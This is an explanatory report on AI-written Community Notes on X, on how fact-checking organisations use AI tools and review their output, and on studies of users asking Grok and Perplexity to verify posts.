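Most AI notes come from the Community Writer, an open-source system that the Community Notes team at SpaceXAI built. If someone asks Grok about the flu hoax and the post enters the largest feed, a program called the Notable Post Model uses the post's content, author and engagement to predict whether it will get a note that X shows. The Community Writer drops posts that are unlikely to get one, including those that too few people will see for a note to collect enough ratings.

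Two versions of Grok, one specially trained on Community Notes data, then research the remaining posts. Each can write up to three drafts or decline to write any, and ClaimOpinion picks the best draft from each version.

Other models then screen the drafts. One predicts whether raters will find a draft helpful. Another compares it with the writer's 100 most recent successes and 100 most recent failures. A third, which comes closest to what a fact-checker would do, compares screenshots of the post with screenshots of the pages the draft cites. If a draft says the flu photograph is three years old, a cited page has to contain exactly the same photograph.

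Once the Community Writer has submitted a note, its Deletion Model checks the ratings every minute. It can delete the note after three ratings if it predicts with very high confidence that the note will fail, and the standard is less strict from the fifth rating. The system may also propose an improved note one hour and three hours later.

Few posts end up with a visible note. Between 2 and 29 June 2026, the largest feed contained 682,889 posts. The Community Writer drafted notes for 76,787 of them and submitted notes for 8,981, and X showed notes on 946.

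Across all the feeds that month, the Community Writer wrote 41% of the notes proposed on X and 52% of those X showed. Its notes received only 22% of contributors' ratings. When it and another writer both proposed notes on a post, it was first 60% of the time. Miller and colleagues also report that X was showing 86% more notes a day in September 2026 than just before it admitted AI writers. They don't estimate how many notes X would have shown without AI.

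All six authors work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, so they are reporting on their own product under rules their team sets. They publish the Community Writer's code, and X publishes the notes and ratings, so outsiders can check much of the analysis. The figures are plausible, but some interpretations are generous. The 22% share of ratings is low partly because the system deletes some notes after three ratings, which stops them from receiving more. Among posts with a note on display, 42% had no note from a human writer, and the paper takes this to mean that people saw the AI's note and were satisfied. Some may have been, but others may never have noticed the post.

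The Community Writer follows the same entry and quota rules as its competitors but may not compete with them on equal terms. It includes a version of Grok trained on Community Notes data, while X prohibits developers from using its content to train or fine-tune a foundation or frontier model (a large general-purpose model such as Grok).

### Why two studies reached opposite results

Outsiders have also compared AI notes with human ones. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, from June 2026, covers every AI writer that used X's official route in the first seven months. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) built an AI writer and ran it for three months. Grok searched for evidence, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini decided whether to write a note and then wrote it. Li and Bakker compared these notes with human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521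 people.

| | R Street Institute | Li and Bakker |
|---|---|---|
| Period | September 2025 to March 2026 | November 2025 to January 2026 |
| AI notes | 31,464 from 24 accounts | 1,614 from one writer |
| Human notes | About 392,000, on any post | 1,332, on the same posts as the AI notes |
| Share of AI notes that X showed | 18.0% | 13.1% |
| Share of human notes that X showed | 8.9% | 18.0% |
| Share of AI notes that raters rejected | 2.3% | 1.1% |
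| Share of human notes that raters rejected | 4.1% | 4.1% |

The choice of posts probably explains much of the difference between the 18.0% for AI notes and the 8.9% for human notes in R Street's data. AI writers work on posts that users have already flagged, while people can write about anything, including obscure cryptocurrency spam that few contributors will see. On the posts in Li and Bakker's test, X showed human notes about twice as often as it did across the platform.

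Comparing notes only on the same posts removes that advantage but exposes a disadvantage for AI. Li and Bakker's AI writer had to wait until users had flagged a post, and on posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came before the AI's. Human notes also received more ratings, with a median of 51 against 22 for AI notes. In the earlier formula, with *r* at 0.5, a note with 51 ratings has an intercept of 0.43 and passes, while an equally liked note with 22 ratings has an intercept of 0.35 and fails.

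To remove this effect, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. AI notes scored slightly higher on average, at 0.21 against 0.18. 2.4% of the AI notes and 1.9% of the human ones would have met X's threshold, a difference that could be due to chance. This AI writer's notes therefore seem to have been at least as helpful to raters as human notes on the same posts. Late arrival should be less of a problem for a newer AI writer with access to the largest feed, as the Community Writer's figures for June suggest.

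The advantage of AI notes varied with raters' political leaning, which the rater factor largely reflects on X. Li and Bakker estimate that neutral and left-leaning raters scored AI notes about 0.10 higher than human notes on the scale from 0 to 1, while right-leaning raters scored them only 0.01 higher. Their AI writer did best on health claims and conspiracy theories, where good sources are plentiful, and had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content.

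In both studies, raters who found fault with a note were more likely to call it unnecessary if AI had written it. On posts that had both AI and human notes, 37% of these raters said the AI's note was unnecessary, compared with 26% for human notes. R Street's data show a similar gap. AI writers often took jokes literally or corrected a detail that was irrelevant to the post's point. One accurately noted that a public figure was at a conference in Germany, although the post was about what people had discussed there.

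R Street also reports that raters approved 88.8% of the AI notes that reached a decision, compared with 68.5% of the human ones. It projects from this that another 6,193 AI notes would appear if people rated the 7,040 that had too few ratings. This assumes that those notes are as good as the ones people chose to rate, which seems optimistic. The institute opposes European-style regulation of platforms and presents Community Notes as evidence for its position, but its data include no comparison with a regulated system.

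### How much control users keep

Users decide whether a note is helpful, not whether it is true, so a false note can pass if people on both sides find it plausible. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found 97% of the Community Notes it examined on COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate, but people wrote those notes before X allowed AI writers. Neither their own paper nor the studies by R Street and by Li and Bakker checked whether AI notes were true. In Li and Bakker's data, critical raters called AI notes incorrect about as often as human ones (24% and 23%), though raters can be wrong.

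Human raters catch some errors. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) found AI-written notes that seemed to be based on information from before Donald Trump's return to the presidency, and contributors kept them off the platform. But a note can cause harm even if contributors don't approve it. In October 2025 an AI writer proposed a note wrongly claiming that an MSNBC video of a protest in Boston was from 2017. X never showed the note to the public, but contributors could see the draft, and screenshots of it spread. Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post he later deleted. A clear "unapproved draft" mark across every proposed note would make such screenshots less convincing.

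In R Street's data, users had not reached a decision on 71.5% of AI notes and 79.5% of human notes. Many had too few ratings, and the algorithm held back others because their support came mainly from one side. The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, from March 2026, cites a study of misleading posts on X for which someone had proposed an accurate note. Users never saw the note on 74% of those posts. The paper also cites research suggesting that 5% to 20% of raters, acting together, could keep chosen notes from appearing. A correct AI note on the flu hoax could therefore go unseen because too few people rated it or because an organised group blocked it.

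The supply of notes is also concentrated. Indicator found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of the notes visible on X in the first three weeks of May 2026. An online tracker, *Helpful Community Notes on X, by type of author*, put AI's share at 53.6% over a week in May, with a peak of 58.8% on 5 May. These percentages include notes that AI drafted and people helped edit. The eight contributors may represent fewer than eight independent operators, because one operator can run several accounts, as the Community Writer's team does.

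Outside developers can still reach large audiences. *World's First AI Community Note*, by nathanpmyoung, the developer behind that note, reports that the project's notes received over 700,000 views in three weeks. The Poynter Institute's *Watching a bot attempt to fact-check* lets the public follow one AI writer's daily work. But by June 2026, more than half of the notes X showed came from the Community Writer alone.

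The same organisation now runs the rating system, controls which posts AI writers can see, and produces most of the displayed notes. If its models misread the ministry's website, they may repeat the mistake under many copies of a post. None of these studies tested whether the Community Writer corrects posts by or about its owners as readily as other posts. An independent check of a random sample of its notes, and of the posts it left uncorrected, would address both concerns better than collecting more ratings.

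Users can still block a note, and they still write notes on some posts that AI doesn't cover. In June, 30% of the posts displaying a note had no AI proposal. But AI now determines most of what users vote on. R Street recommends easing the shortage of ratings by adding AI raters, whose ratings would count less than people's. If those raters were built on the same models as the AI writers, they would tend to approve the same mistakes, which would weaken the system's main safeguard.

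### What happens when people edit the AI's draft

In February 2026 X introduced Collaborative Notes, which give people a larger part in the writing. An experienced contributor flags a post, Grok drafts a note, and contributors rate it and suggest changes. Grok then selects which suggestions to include in a new version. In *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) analysed all 19,146 note versions written by 5 May, which covered 10,600 posts.

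Final versions of the notes scored higher on average than first drafts, and notes with more revisions improved more. Some of the largest gains came after Grok adopted suggestions that challenged a claim in the draft. Grok adopted 38% of suggestions about sources but only 1% of those that expressed a moral or personal opinion.

Yet X showed only 1.8% of collaborative notes, compared with 14.1% of notes AI wrote alone and 9.0% of notes people wrote alone. A shortage of raters seems to explain much of the difference. The median collaborative note had five raters, against 12 for AI notes and 23 for human notes. Each new version also needs its own ratings, and only 41% of the people who rated a first version rated the second. De and colleagues suggest carrying some earlier ratings forward.

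The posts may also have been harder to write successful notes for, since no one had proposed any other kind of note on 76.5% of them. The low rate therefore doesn't prove that editing makes notes less successful. Collaborative Notes give people more influence over wording, but only a narrower group takes part. Most of the raters had already earned the right to write notes themselves, and their views were more polarised than those of other raters.

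### Could X publish notes by precedent?

Laprevotte's November 2026 paper proposes a way to show more notes without collecting more ratings. A note would appear if the ratings behind it were at least as strong as those behind five notes that X had already shown. The earlier notes could be on any subject, so a note about the flu hoax could rely on precedents about football.

The rule compares the notes on eight measures, four for each side of the viewpoint scale:

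- how strongly raters on that side support the note
- how strongly they oppose it
- how many of them have rated it
- how many of those raters hold views far from the centre

The new note has to match or beat each precedent on every measure. It also needs a minimum amount of support, and it fails if any rejected note had ratings at least as good on every measure. It must still pass after the software adds one imaginary, strongly negative rating to either side.

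Laprevotte tested the rule on 857,256 notes from November 2025 to August 2026. It would have published 35,945 notes that X did not, and adding these to the notes X already showed would have raised the total by 39%. For notes that both systems published, the new rule was faster by a median of 0.9 hours. The mean gain was 9.3 hours because X took very long to publish some notes.

Laprevotte judged quality using ratings from people to whom X had shown notes at random, because they are less likely to have chosen a note out of interest in its topic. They rated the extra notes helpful 85.8% of the time, compared with 86.5% for notes that only X published and 90.8% for all of X's published notes, so the extra notes were somewhat worse than X's usual standard. About a third of the extra notes that passed the rule early would have failed it once all the ratings were in, so X would need to keep checking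 them.

The rule would also change how people could manipulate the system. In Laprevotte's simulations, one established account could suppress 5.6% of the notes it targeted, down from 24.4% under the current system. But five accounts working together could get 17.7% of their chosen notes published, up from 4.0%. That trade-off is a poor one if the promoted notes are false, because a false correction carries the authority of the whole system. The test replayed old ratings, so it couldn't show how people would have reacted to the extra notes. X could reasonably try the rule on a small share of notes and check their accuracy before adopting it more widely.

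### Taking notes to other countries

Meta bases its Community Notes on X's open-source algorithm but told the Oversight Board that it "does not plan to allow AI note writers". Contributors may use AI to help them write, but a person has to submit each note and counts as its author. This prevents automated accounts from submitting most of the notes, though it doesn't ensure that people check what the AI wrote. As on X, most notes go unpublished, and Meta reported in September 2025 that only about 6% of its notes had appeared.

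Meta asked the Board which countries it should leave out when it expands notes beyond the United States. The Board's opinion sets out conditions under which Meta should delay notes or not introduce them, but neither endorses nor opposes the expansion. The Board said it had too little data to judge how well Meta's notes worked.

| Condition in the country | The Board's advice |
|---|---|
| Repressive government and weak civil society | Leave the country out at first, until Meta has shown that it can protect contributors' identities and has a clear policy on police requests for data |
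| Major election where notes could endanger political institutions | Don't introduce notes before or during the election if Meta's safeguards are inadequate |
| History of large, coordinated disinformation networks | Leave the country out at first, until data show that Meta can prevent manipulation |
| Crisis or long-running conflict | Don't introduce notes |
| Languages that Meta's system can't handle well | Delay |
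| Divisions too complex for a single scale | Use extreme caution, and start in places similar to those where Meta already has data |
| Persistent obstacles to internet access | Leave the country out |

The concern about complex divisions arises because the formula gives each rater a single factor. If two large groups disagree about most things but share a prejudice against a smaller group, a false note about the smaller group could win support from both, and the algorithm would treat their shared prejudice as agreement across a divide. The scale also may not capture the division that matters most. An expert told the Board that if people's ratings depended mainly on their opinion of a football star, the algorithm would learn that scale instead of a political one.

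The Board's concern about speed was greatest in crises. The Board cites an analysis of five prominent accounts that spread false information during the 2024 UK riots after the Southport attack. At the height of the riots, only one of their 1,060 posts received a Community Note on X.

The Board advised Meta to give more weight to conditions in which notes could cause harm than to those in which they might only fail to prevent it. It also asked Meta to report every six months during the initial expansion on the criteria it used and how it applied them to each country.

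Meta says it is implementing this recommendation "in part". In its *Community Notes PAO* (2026), it says it will "fully consider" the criteria and intends to update the Board on its progress and on any criteria it uses. It doesn't promise a report every six months or commit to leaving out any kind of country. As of 5 June, Meta therefore remains free to decide which conditions count and how much to disclose.

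The Latin American test that followed, in which the notes stay hidden, limits the immediate risk to readers and could produce the local evidence the Board found missing. It doesn't remove the risk to contributors, whose ratings could reveal their political views if a government obtained the data. Meta told the Board it plans to publish data comparable to X's, which would let outsiders check how the algorithm divides raters in each country before any notes appear there.

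## What should fact-checkers hand over to AI?

A fact-checking organisation publishes verdicts under its own name, so it is responsible for any mistakes AI introduces into them. Most now accept that risk for some of their work. The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026) draws on a survey of 141 organisations in 71 countries. Only 5% used no AI tools in 2025, down from 20% a year earlier, and 53% had built AI into their routine work. They used it mostly for research (77%) and translation (56%), and less often for writing or editing (31%).

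### Monitoring and choosing claims

Fact-checkers start the day by finding something to check, and more than 40 organisations in 30 countries have used tools from Full Fact, a British charity, to do this. Its *How AI can help fact checkers* (2025) describes software that collects news, broadcasts, podcasts, social media posts and parliamentary records, transcribes speech and splits everything into sentences, about a third of a million on a typical weekday. Models then label each claim by topic, type and speaker. The software drops predictions, which nobody can verify yet, and Full Fact says this kind of labelling reduces hundreds of thousands of items to tens of thousands. The software scores the rest by how likely they are to be worth checking and lists the highest scorers each morning.

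The best figures on time saved come from a pilot in the Arab world. Full Fact's *Strengthening Arab fact checking* (2026) reports surveys of 15 organisations before and after they used an Arabic version of the tools. Thirteen said the tools significantly sped up their work. Twelve could check speeches live, including seven that couldn't before. Before the pilot, only one organisation kept its daily monitoring under an hour, while after it eight could extract the claims from interviews and speeches in that time.

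These are users' own estimates, published by the charity that licenses the tools, and at least ten organisations in the pilot didn't complete both surveys. The tools supported more than 145 published fact-checks over four months, or fewer than two a month for each of the more than 25 organisations taking part. Faster monitoring therefore seems to have produced at most a modest number of extra articles.

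A monitoring tool's worst errors are the claims it fails to list, because nobody sees that they are missing. These tools are particularly weak on speech. In *Africa’s dominant news source is underprepared for AI disinformation*, Ohamadike (2026) cites a survey of 38 African countries in which 59% of people got news from the radio at least a few times a week. But a Nigerian journalist, one of ten fact-checking professionals interviewed by Warren and colleagues, said that most AI tools did not understand African accents. If the flu hoax spread through a Hausa phone-in programme, a tool that transcribes only standard English would miss it.

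Fact-checkers can have their AI tools built locally. Ismail (2026), in *Fighting fake news with AI*, describes a team in Abuja that develops AI tools for Dubawa, a West African fact-checking project. The tools are for local media and the public, and focus on African news. Local developers can test their software on the voices and rumours it will have to process, but a newsroom would still need to know how many false claims it misses.

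Full Fact also scores claims by the harm they could do, according to a newsletter from the International Fact-Checking Network. An editor can overrule a harm score in seconds, but only if the claim scored high enough to make the list, so someone should read a few randomly chosen low-scoring claims every week.

### Matching, evidence and the verdict

Once a fact-checker has debunked the flu hoax, Full Fact's matching tool looks for repeats in everything it monitors. An early version compared sentences by meaning alone and often confused different people or places, so the developers added a component that checks whether two sentences refer to the same people, organisations and numbers. More recently, they added a generative model that needs fewer examples to learn a new language. A match alerts a person, who may ask a politician or newspaper for a correction, so a wrong match takes up only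 a few minutes of the fact-checker's time.

Gathering evidence is harder to hand over to AI. The fact-checkers Warren and colleagues interviewed wanted primary sources, such as court documents, official statements and raw data, while automated systems tend to rely on news articles and Wikipedia. When the records don't settle a claim, a person still has to call officials.

Chatbots are more useful for finding a passage in a long report. Even there, Solopova (2025) reports in *From Trust to Truth*, German and Ukrainian fact-checkers found invented page numbers and sources. They also said that chatbots favoured sources confirming what the user already suspected. Models have improved since then, but this bias is easy to miss because every source may be real. A fact-checker who asks for proof that the recall is a hoax should also ask for the best evidence that it happened.

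Fact-checkers spend a growing share of their day checking images. By October 2026, nearly a quarter of the fact-checks counted in Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026) concerned AI-generated content. Several of Warren and colleagues' interviewees ran the same picture through more than one synthetic-media detector and compared the results. The Ukrainian organisation VoxUkraine told Solopova that its tools were usually right when they flagged something but missed fakes that a person would easily catch. Fact-checkers can therefore give a flag some weight, but should give very little to the absence of one.

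Full Fact never asks its models whether a claim is true. In early 2025 it said this was because no model could answer reliably. Some evidence supported this. Warren and colleagues cite a test in which professional journalists found that one tool classified only 59% of claims correctly and that only 58% of the evidence sentences it retrieved were relevant. Models that search the web have since weakened this argument. The organisation still has a good reason to leave the verdict to a person, because it has to defend that verdict to the people it names.

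### Drafting, translation and publication

People write and edit Full Fact's articles. Elsewhere, several fact-checkers whose first language isn't English told Warren and colleagues that they used chatbots to improve their prose or summarise a finished fact-check. These uses are fairly safe because the writer already knows what the article should say. Asking AI to write the article from a folder of evidence saves more time, but the AI can add a plausible sentence that none of the evidence supports.

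Translation lets a small team reach more readers, and 61% of the organisations in the network's survey now publish in more than one language at least occasionally. But an editor who can't read the second language can't check the translation. If an AI tool turns "the ministry suspended one batch" into "the ministry recalled the vaccine", the fact-check repeats the hoax in that language. Someone who speaks the language has to read the translation before publication.

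The last steps are mostly human work: offering a right of reply, approving the article and correcting it later. Software can add ClaimReview, machine-readable tags that help search engines find a fact-check, and can monitor for new copies of the claim.

### An overnight run on 82 photographs

Much of this division of labour assumes that AI handles small, separate tasks, but in *Manual fact-checking is over*, the digital literacy researcher Mike Caulfield (2026) describes an agent that does nearly all of them in a single run. He built it in about a month, after eight years of work on automated fact-checkers, and tuned it on a couple of hundred examples. In November 2026 it ran unattended overnight on 82 photographs from X, some authentic and some fake.

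One post claimed to show Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez buying a video game together as children in 2004. The agent found a 2011 interview that placed their first meeting around 2009. It also noticed Xbox copies of the game on the shelf behind them, and found the publisher's announcement that the Xbox version would reach shops in June 2005. In another case, it traced a picture of actor John Cena in a red floral dress to a film-set photograph in which he wore a black T-shirt and a checked miniskirt.

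Caulfield called the checks brilliant and said they saved hours, but added that the work "requires human validation". Many of the checks relied on older fact-checks, some of which covered the same photograph. Caulfield predicts that by mid-2027 every fact-checker will be supervising a largely batched, AI-driven process.

The examples are impressive, and the links let a reader confirm the reasoning, but the examples only show what the agent can do on a good case. Caulfield built the agent, chose the examples, was the only judge and published no error count, so a reader can't tell how often the agent fails, how many authentic photographs it called fake, or how a fact-checker would have done on the same set. Even if all 82 checks had been right, the agent's true error rate could plausibly be as high as 3.6% (the upper limit at 95% confidence), which would mean about three wrong checks a night.

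An agent is also particularly well suited to tracing photographs from X, because earlier copies are often online. But tracing the flu photograph to its source would not show whether the ministry had ordered a recall that morning.

The prediction is probably right about the direction but too sweeping about the date. In the network's survey, 73% of organisations expected AI to play a supporting role over the next three years, and the share expecting it to take the lead fell from 13% to 6%. They answered in February 2026, before the newest models came out, so some will have changed their minds. But 49% named high costs as a barrier, and 45% named a lack of reliable tools. Solopova found that few of the tools built during years of joint projects between newsrooms and AI researchers had entered daily use. VoxUkraine's team could not identify a task it was ready to delegate to an AI agent.

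Reviewing the output may limit the pace more than producing it. A reviewer who spends 15 minutes on each of 82 checks needs more than 20 hours. Spending two minutes on each reduces the total to under three hours, but leaves time for little more than reading the text and opening a link.

### When a reviewer adds a real check

Hrckova and colleagues, who interviewed Central European fact-checkers, propose "autonomation", an approach from Toyota's factories in which machines work without constant supervision and people can quickly correct the machines' mistakes. Toyota's early looms stopped by themselves when a thread broke. But a language model that misreads a recall notice usually carries on and writes a fluent verdict, so the reviewer has to find the error.

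People are not very good at checking AI output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people worked with AI suggestions on an annotation task. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. Research summarised in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) found that assessors who saw a model's answer before forming their own tended to conform to it, even when it was demonstrably wrong. As they tired, they often just agreed with the model instead of checking its answers.

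Experiments on whether AI explanations improve fact-checking give mixed results. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites a study in which written explanations helped laypeople detect untrustworthy articles as accurately as professional journalists. Warren and colleagues add that the explanations didn't improve the journalists' own performance. Lim (2023), in *XAI in Automated Fact-Checking?*, tested five kinds of explanation on 180 Americans and found only modest effects. The explanations made participants' judgements more uniform, which suggests that participants were relying on the tool. Reviewers who rely on the same tool will tend to make the same mistakes when it is wrong.

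The most informative experiment also measured what people did with the evidence. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) showed 208 laypeople eight claims, each with an AI verdict, a certainty score and two evidence documents they could open on the same screen. Half the verdicts were wrong. Participants chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. One group saw reasons for the verdict, another saw reasons for the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw only the verdict and score.

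| | Reasons for the verdict | Reasons for uncertainty | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the AI's verdict when it was right | 76% | 71% | 73% |
| Used the AI's verdict when it was wrong | 39% | 32% | 36% |
| Opened all the evidence | 57% | 55% | 83% |

The differences in the first two rows were small enough to be due to chance, but the difference in the third was not. People who got an explanation were much less likely to read all the evidence. The explanations did no measurable harm here, perhaps because the evidence was one click away. In earlier studies where people had to follow links to outside pages, only 10% to 28% did so.

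Suppose a newsroom's AI is right about 900 of 1,000 claims, and its reviewers behave like these participants. They would approve about 697 verdicts, 36 of them wrong, and send the other 303 back for more research, though 239 of those would be right. Review would cut the error rate among approved verdicts from 10% to about 5%, but fact-checkers would have to repeat a lot of work. Professionals might do better than laypeople. But half of the verdicts in the experiment were wrong, and a reviewer who sees one mistake in ten verdicts, or one in a hundred, has more reason to stop checking.

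*Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research finding that explanations reduce over-reliance on AI when checking its answer is much easier than solving the problem yourself. This fits Caulfield's examples. Few people would think of looking up when a game came out on Xbox, but anyone can open the announcement and read the date. A statement such as "no evidence of a recall was found" is much harder to check, because the reviewer has to repeat the search to know whether the AI looked in the right places. Newsrooms should give most of their reviewers' time to verdicts based on the AI finding no evidence.

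*Trusting the Tool* also cites evidence that people rely less on AI when they must decide before seeing its answer. A fact-checker could read the evidence on the flu post and write down a provisional verdict before looking at the AI's. Some newsrooms already require several colleagues to agree before publishing, but this is a weaker safeguard if they all started from the same AI draft.

Georgetown University's TrueMedia combines several AI detectors to judge whether media are AI-generated, and also checks whether text is true. It promises that "Every decision determined by a model is checked by a human." This is a good policy if the human examines the evidence and not mainly the model's score. Knowing how often reviewers overturn the models' decisions would help outsiders assess this, although a low rate could mean either that the models are excellent or that the reviewers are passive. Any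 newsroom can find out which by adding a few drafts with known errors to the queue and counting how many its reviewers catch.

The following division would let AI do most of the searching and sorting while keeping people where they can still change the outcome.

| Step | Hand over to AI | What a person should do |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and choosing | Transcribing, sorting and ranking | Decide what to investigate, and sample what the tool ranked low |
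| Matching | Finding possible repeats | Compare the wording before contacting anyone |
| Evidence | Searching, tracing images, finding passages in long documents | Open every source the verdict relies on, and make the phone calls |
| Verdict | Offering a second opinion | Reach a provisional verdict first, and make the final one |
| Drafting and translation | Summaries, language editing and first translations | Check each factual sentence against its source, in each language |
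| Publication | Adding tags and watching for new copies | Offer a right of reply, approve the article and correct mistakes |

### What professional codes and EU law require

The International Fact-Checking Network's Code of Principles requires members to disclose their methods and document each fact-check so that others can replicate it. AI makes replication harder because a chatbot may give a reader a different answer later. A Polish fact-checker told Warren and colleagues that their team avoided paid AI-recognition tools so that readers could repeat its checks. Fact-checkers can still use a chatbot to find sources, such as a ministry's web page, if they cite those sources and never the chatbot's own conclusion.

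Half of the organisations in the network's survey had formal guidelines on AI, up from 32% in 2024, and another 27% were writing them. Fewer, 40%, said they tell readers when AI has played a significant part in a fact-check, while 5% said they don't and 52% said the question did not apply to them. Some of the 52% hadn't adopted AI, but others may use it for research or translation and not consider that significant. A short note listing the steps AI performed would spare readers from guessing.

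European fact-checkers also have their own code, from the European Fact-Checking Standards Network. Whichever code a newsroom follows, it should add a rule about AI errors to its corrections policy. The same fault can affect many articles, so an editor who finds a mistranslated recall notice should check everything else the tool translated, whether or not anyone has complained. The editor can do this only if the newsroom records which tool it used on each article.

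The EU's AI Act has required clear labels on AI-generated text about matters of public interest since 2 August 2026, the date given in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), a notice from Malta's data protection regulator, the IDPC. The labelling duties in the accompanying voluntary code cover such text only if no human editor has reviewed it, according to CEPIS's *European Commission Publishes Final AI Content Labelling Code of Practice*. Signatories promise to have a policy for human review or editorial control before publication, and a person or organisation must hold editorial responsibility (European Audiovisual Observatory, 2026). Media companies can rely on their existing editorial procedures.

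An AI-drafted article about the flu hoax could therefore appear without a label if an editor had reviewed it. This is sensible if the editor opened the sources, but if the editor approved the article by habit, readers would lose the label and get little in return. A newsroom that relies on the exception should be able to say who reviewed the text and which sources they opened.

### Who pays for the fact-checkers and their tools

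Fact-checkers depend on technology companies for money as well as software. Meta's fact-checking programme supplied an average of 34% of organisations' revenue in 2025, down from 46% in 2024, according to the network's survey. TikTok's share fell from 12% to 5%, while grants stayed at about 46%. The published averages for all sources add up to well over 100%, so they are more reliable for the trend than for the exact shares. More than half of organisations (57%) got at least half their income from a single source, and only 23% called their finances sustainable.

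Some fact-checking projects have already closed. *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026), conducted for Duke University's Reporters' Lab, found that more than 30 projects stopped in 2025 and ten started, leaving 437 active in June 2026. Ireland's Logically Facts stopped publishing after losing its income from Meta and TikTok. Others face the same risk because many of Meta's remaining foreign contracts run only to the end of December 2026. *Fighting misinformation* (Big Give, 2026), an appeal for Full Fact, says that big technology companies cut the charity's funding to avoid becoming political targets. This is the charity's own account of their motives, in a request for donations, but it did lose the funding.

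A platform's money is more likely to influence which claims get checked than what the verdicts are, and none of these figures shows that it has changed a verdict. A team that Meta pays to rate Facebook posts has less time for radio programmes and ministers' speeches. In the survey, 78% of organisations named Meta's platforms among their main sources of false content, perhaps partly because 56% of them worked for its programme.

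Partnerships can also create a conflict of interest even when they don't involve ratings. allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026) reports that Dubawa agreed in November 2026 to make educational videos for TikTok's Election Centre before Nigeria's 2027 elections. Dubawa should mention the partnership whenever it publishes a fact-check about TikTok's handling of election content, though the videos may well help voters.

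Dependence on tools can be just as serious. Google's charitable arm supported the development of Full Fact's AI (Full Fact, 2024). When Google cut its funding in 2025, the Arab organisations in the pilot lost access to the tools, and the head of the network that organised the pilot said their specialists had gone back to laborious manual work. A vendor could cause similar disruption by raising its prices or withdrawing a model. Fact-checkers also investigate false claims by chatbots, so they may have to criticise the company whose model their own software uses.

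AI tools also depend on fact-checkers, since agents like Caulfield's draw heavily on past fact-checks. Yet only 3% of organisations had a formal agreement with an AI company in 2025, and 63% let AI companies' software copy their websites freely. Charging for that access could bring in some money, but it could also make chatbots' answers worse and add another technology company to fact-checkers' funders. Whether or not they charge, newsrooms should keep their own copy of their archive and test a second tool before they need it, preferably one they can run on their own computers.

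## What happens when people ask AI whether something is true?

A fact-checker can catch an AI's mistake before publication, but no editor reviews the answer when someone asks a chatbot about the flu post. Most of these exchanges are private. On X, however, users have been able since March 2025 to tag the chatbot Grok under a post, ask "is this true?" and get a public reply. These exchanges give researchers a record of what people doubt and how Grok answers.

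### What people ask about

In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) analysed 1,671,841 English-language requests to check posts on X between February and September 2025. Users sent the requests to Grok and to Perplexity, another AI service with an account on X. These requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots and mostly concerned politics, economics and current events.

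People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the reverse was true of Perplexity. Supporters of both parties were more likely to question posts by Republicans, and both bots rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate more often. Earlier studies using fact-checkers and crowds found the same pattern, so it probably isn't specific to the bots. But users chose which posts to question, so the results don't measure how accurate each party's posts are overall.

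*Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) covers requests of every kind and in every language during Grok's first three months in X's threads. In its sample of 169,137 exchanges, 17.8% of users' messages asked Grok to verify something and 36.6% asked for other information. About three-quarters of the users appeared only once, but many may have asked again, because the sample includes only some of Grok's replies. The replies typically reached few people besides the person who asked.

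People often doubt posts that are accurate. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, collected 47,899 requests to Grok from January and February 2026. Grok gave a clear verdict on 19,042 of the posts in their final sample and rated 51.4% of them true. These ratings are Grok's own, but the researchers also put 600 of the requests to a Perplexity model. Where that model could reach a verdict, it agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. Some users were mocking the poster instead of asking a real question, but leaving out requests that seemed insincere raised the share of true posts only to 53.2%.

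The earlier example of a user checking doubtful posts assumed that half of them were false, and these figures suggest that was about right. Users therefore also need confirmation that accurate posts are true, which other systems rarely provide. Community Notes never displays a note that vouches for a post, although contributors had written 2,981 such notes on the posts in Wack and Warren's sample. In a collection of about 118,000 claims checked by 39 professional organisations, only 8% of the verdicts were "true". Customers who doubt the pharmacist's accurate recall notice may be able to get quick confirmation only from a chatbot.

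### How often the answers are right

Renault and colleagues compared the two bots with each other, and compared both with human fact-checkers on a sample of 100 posts.

| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Grok and Perplexity | 52.6% |
| Grok and fact-checkers | 54.5% |
| Perplexity and fact-checkers | 57.7% |
| Fact-checkers with one another | 64.0% |

The first row covers every post that both bots rated. On another 13.6% of these posts, one bot rated the claim true and the other rated it false. If those claims were all either true or false, one bot was wrong each time, so the two had an average error rate of at least 6.8%. The real rate must be higher, because this calculation leaves out the claims that both bots got wrong.

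The last row shows that fact-checkers agreed with one another only 64% of the time. A bot that judged posts as a typical fact-checker does would therefore score 64%, so 54.5% is not as poor as it first looks. Renault and colleagues still found that both bots scored significantly below the human level. The sample was small, however, and a simple percentage based on 100 posts can easily be off by ten points in either direction. A revised version of the paper from September 2026 used 188 posts. According to Wack and Warren, Grok-3 agreed with fact-checkers 57.9% of the time in that version, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time.

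Grok also did better when the researchers reached it through its programming interface, which developers use to connect their own software to the model. Its agreement with fact-checkers then did not differ significantly from the fact-checkers' agreement with one another. The interface may use a different version of the model, or the same model with different instructions. Either way, testing Grok through the interface can make the product people use on X seem more reliable than it is.

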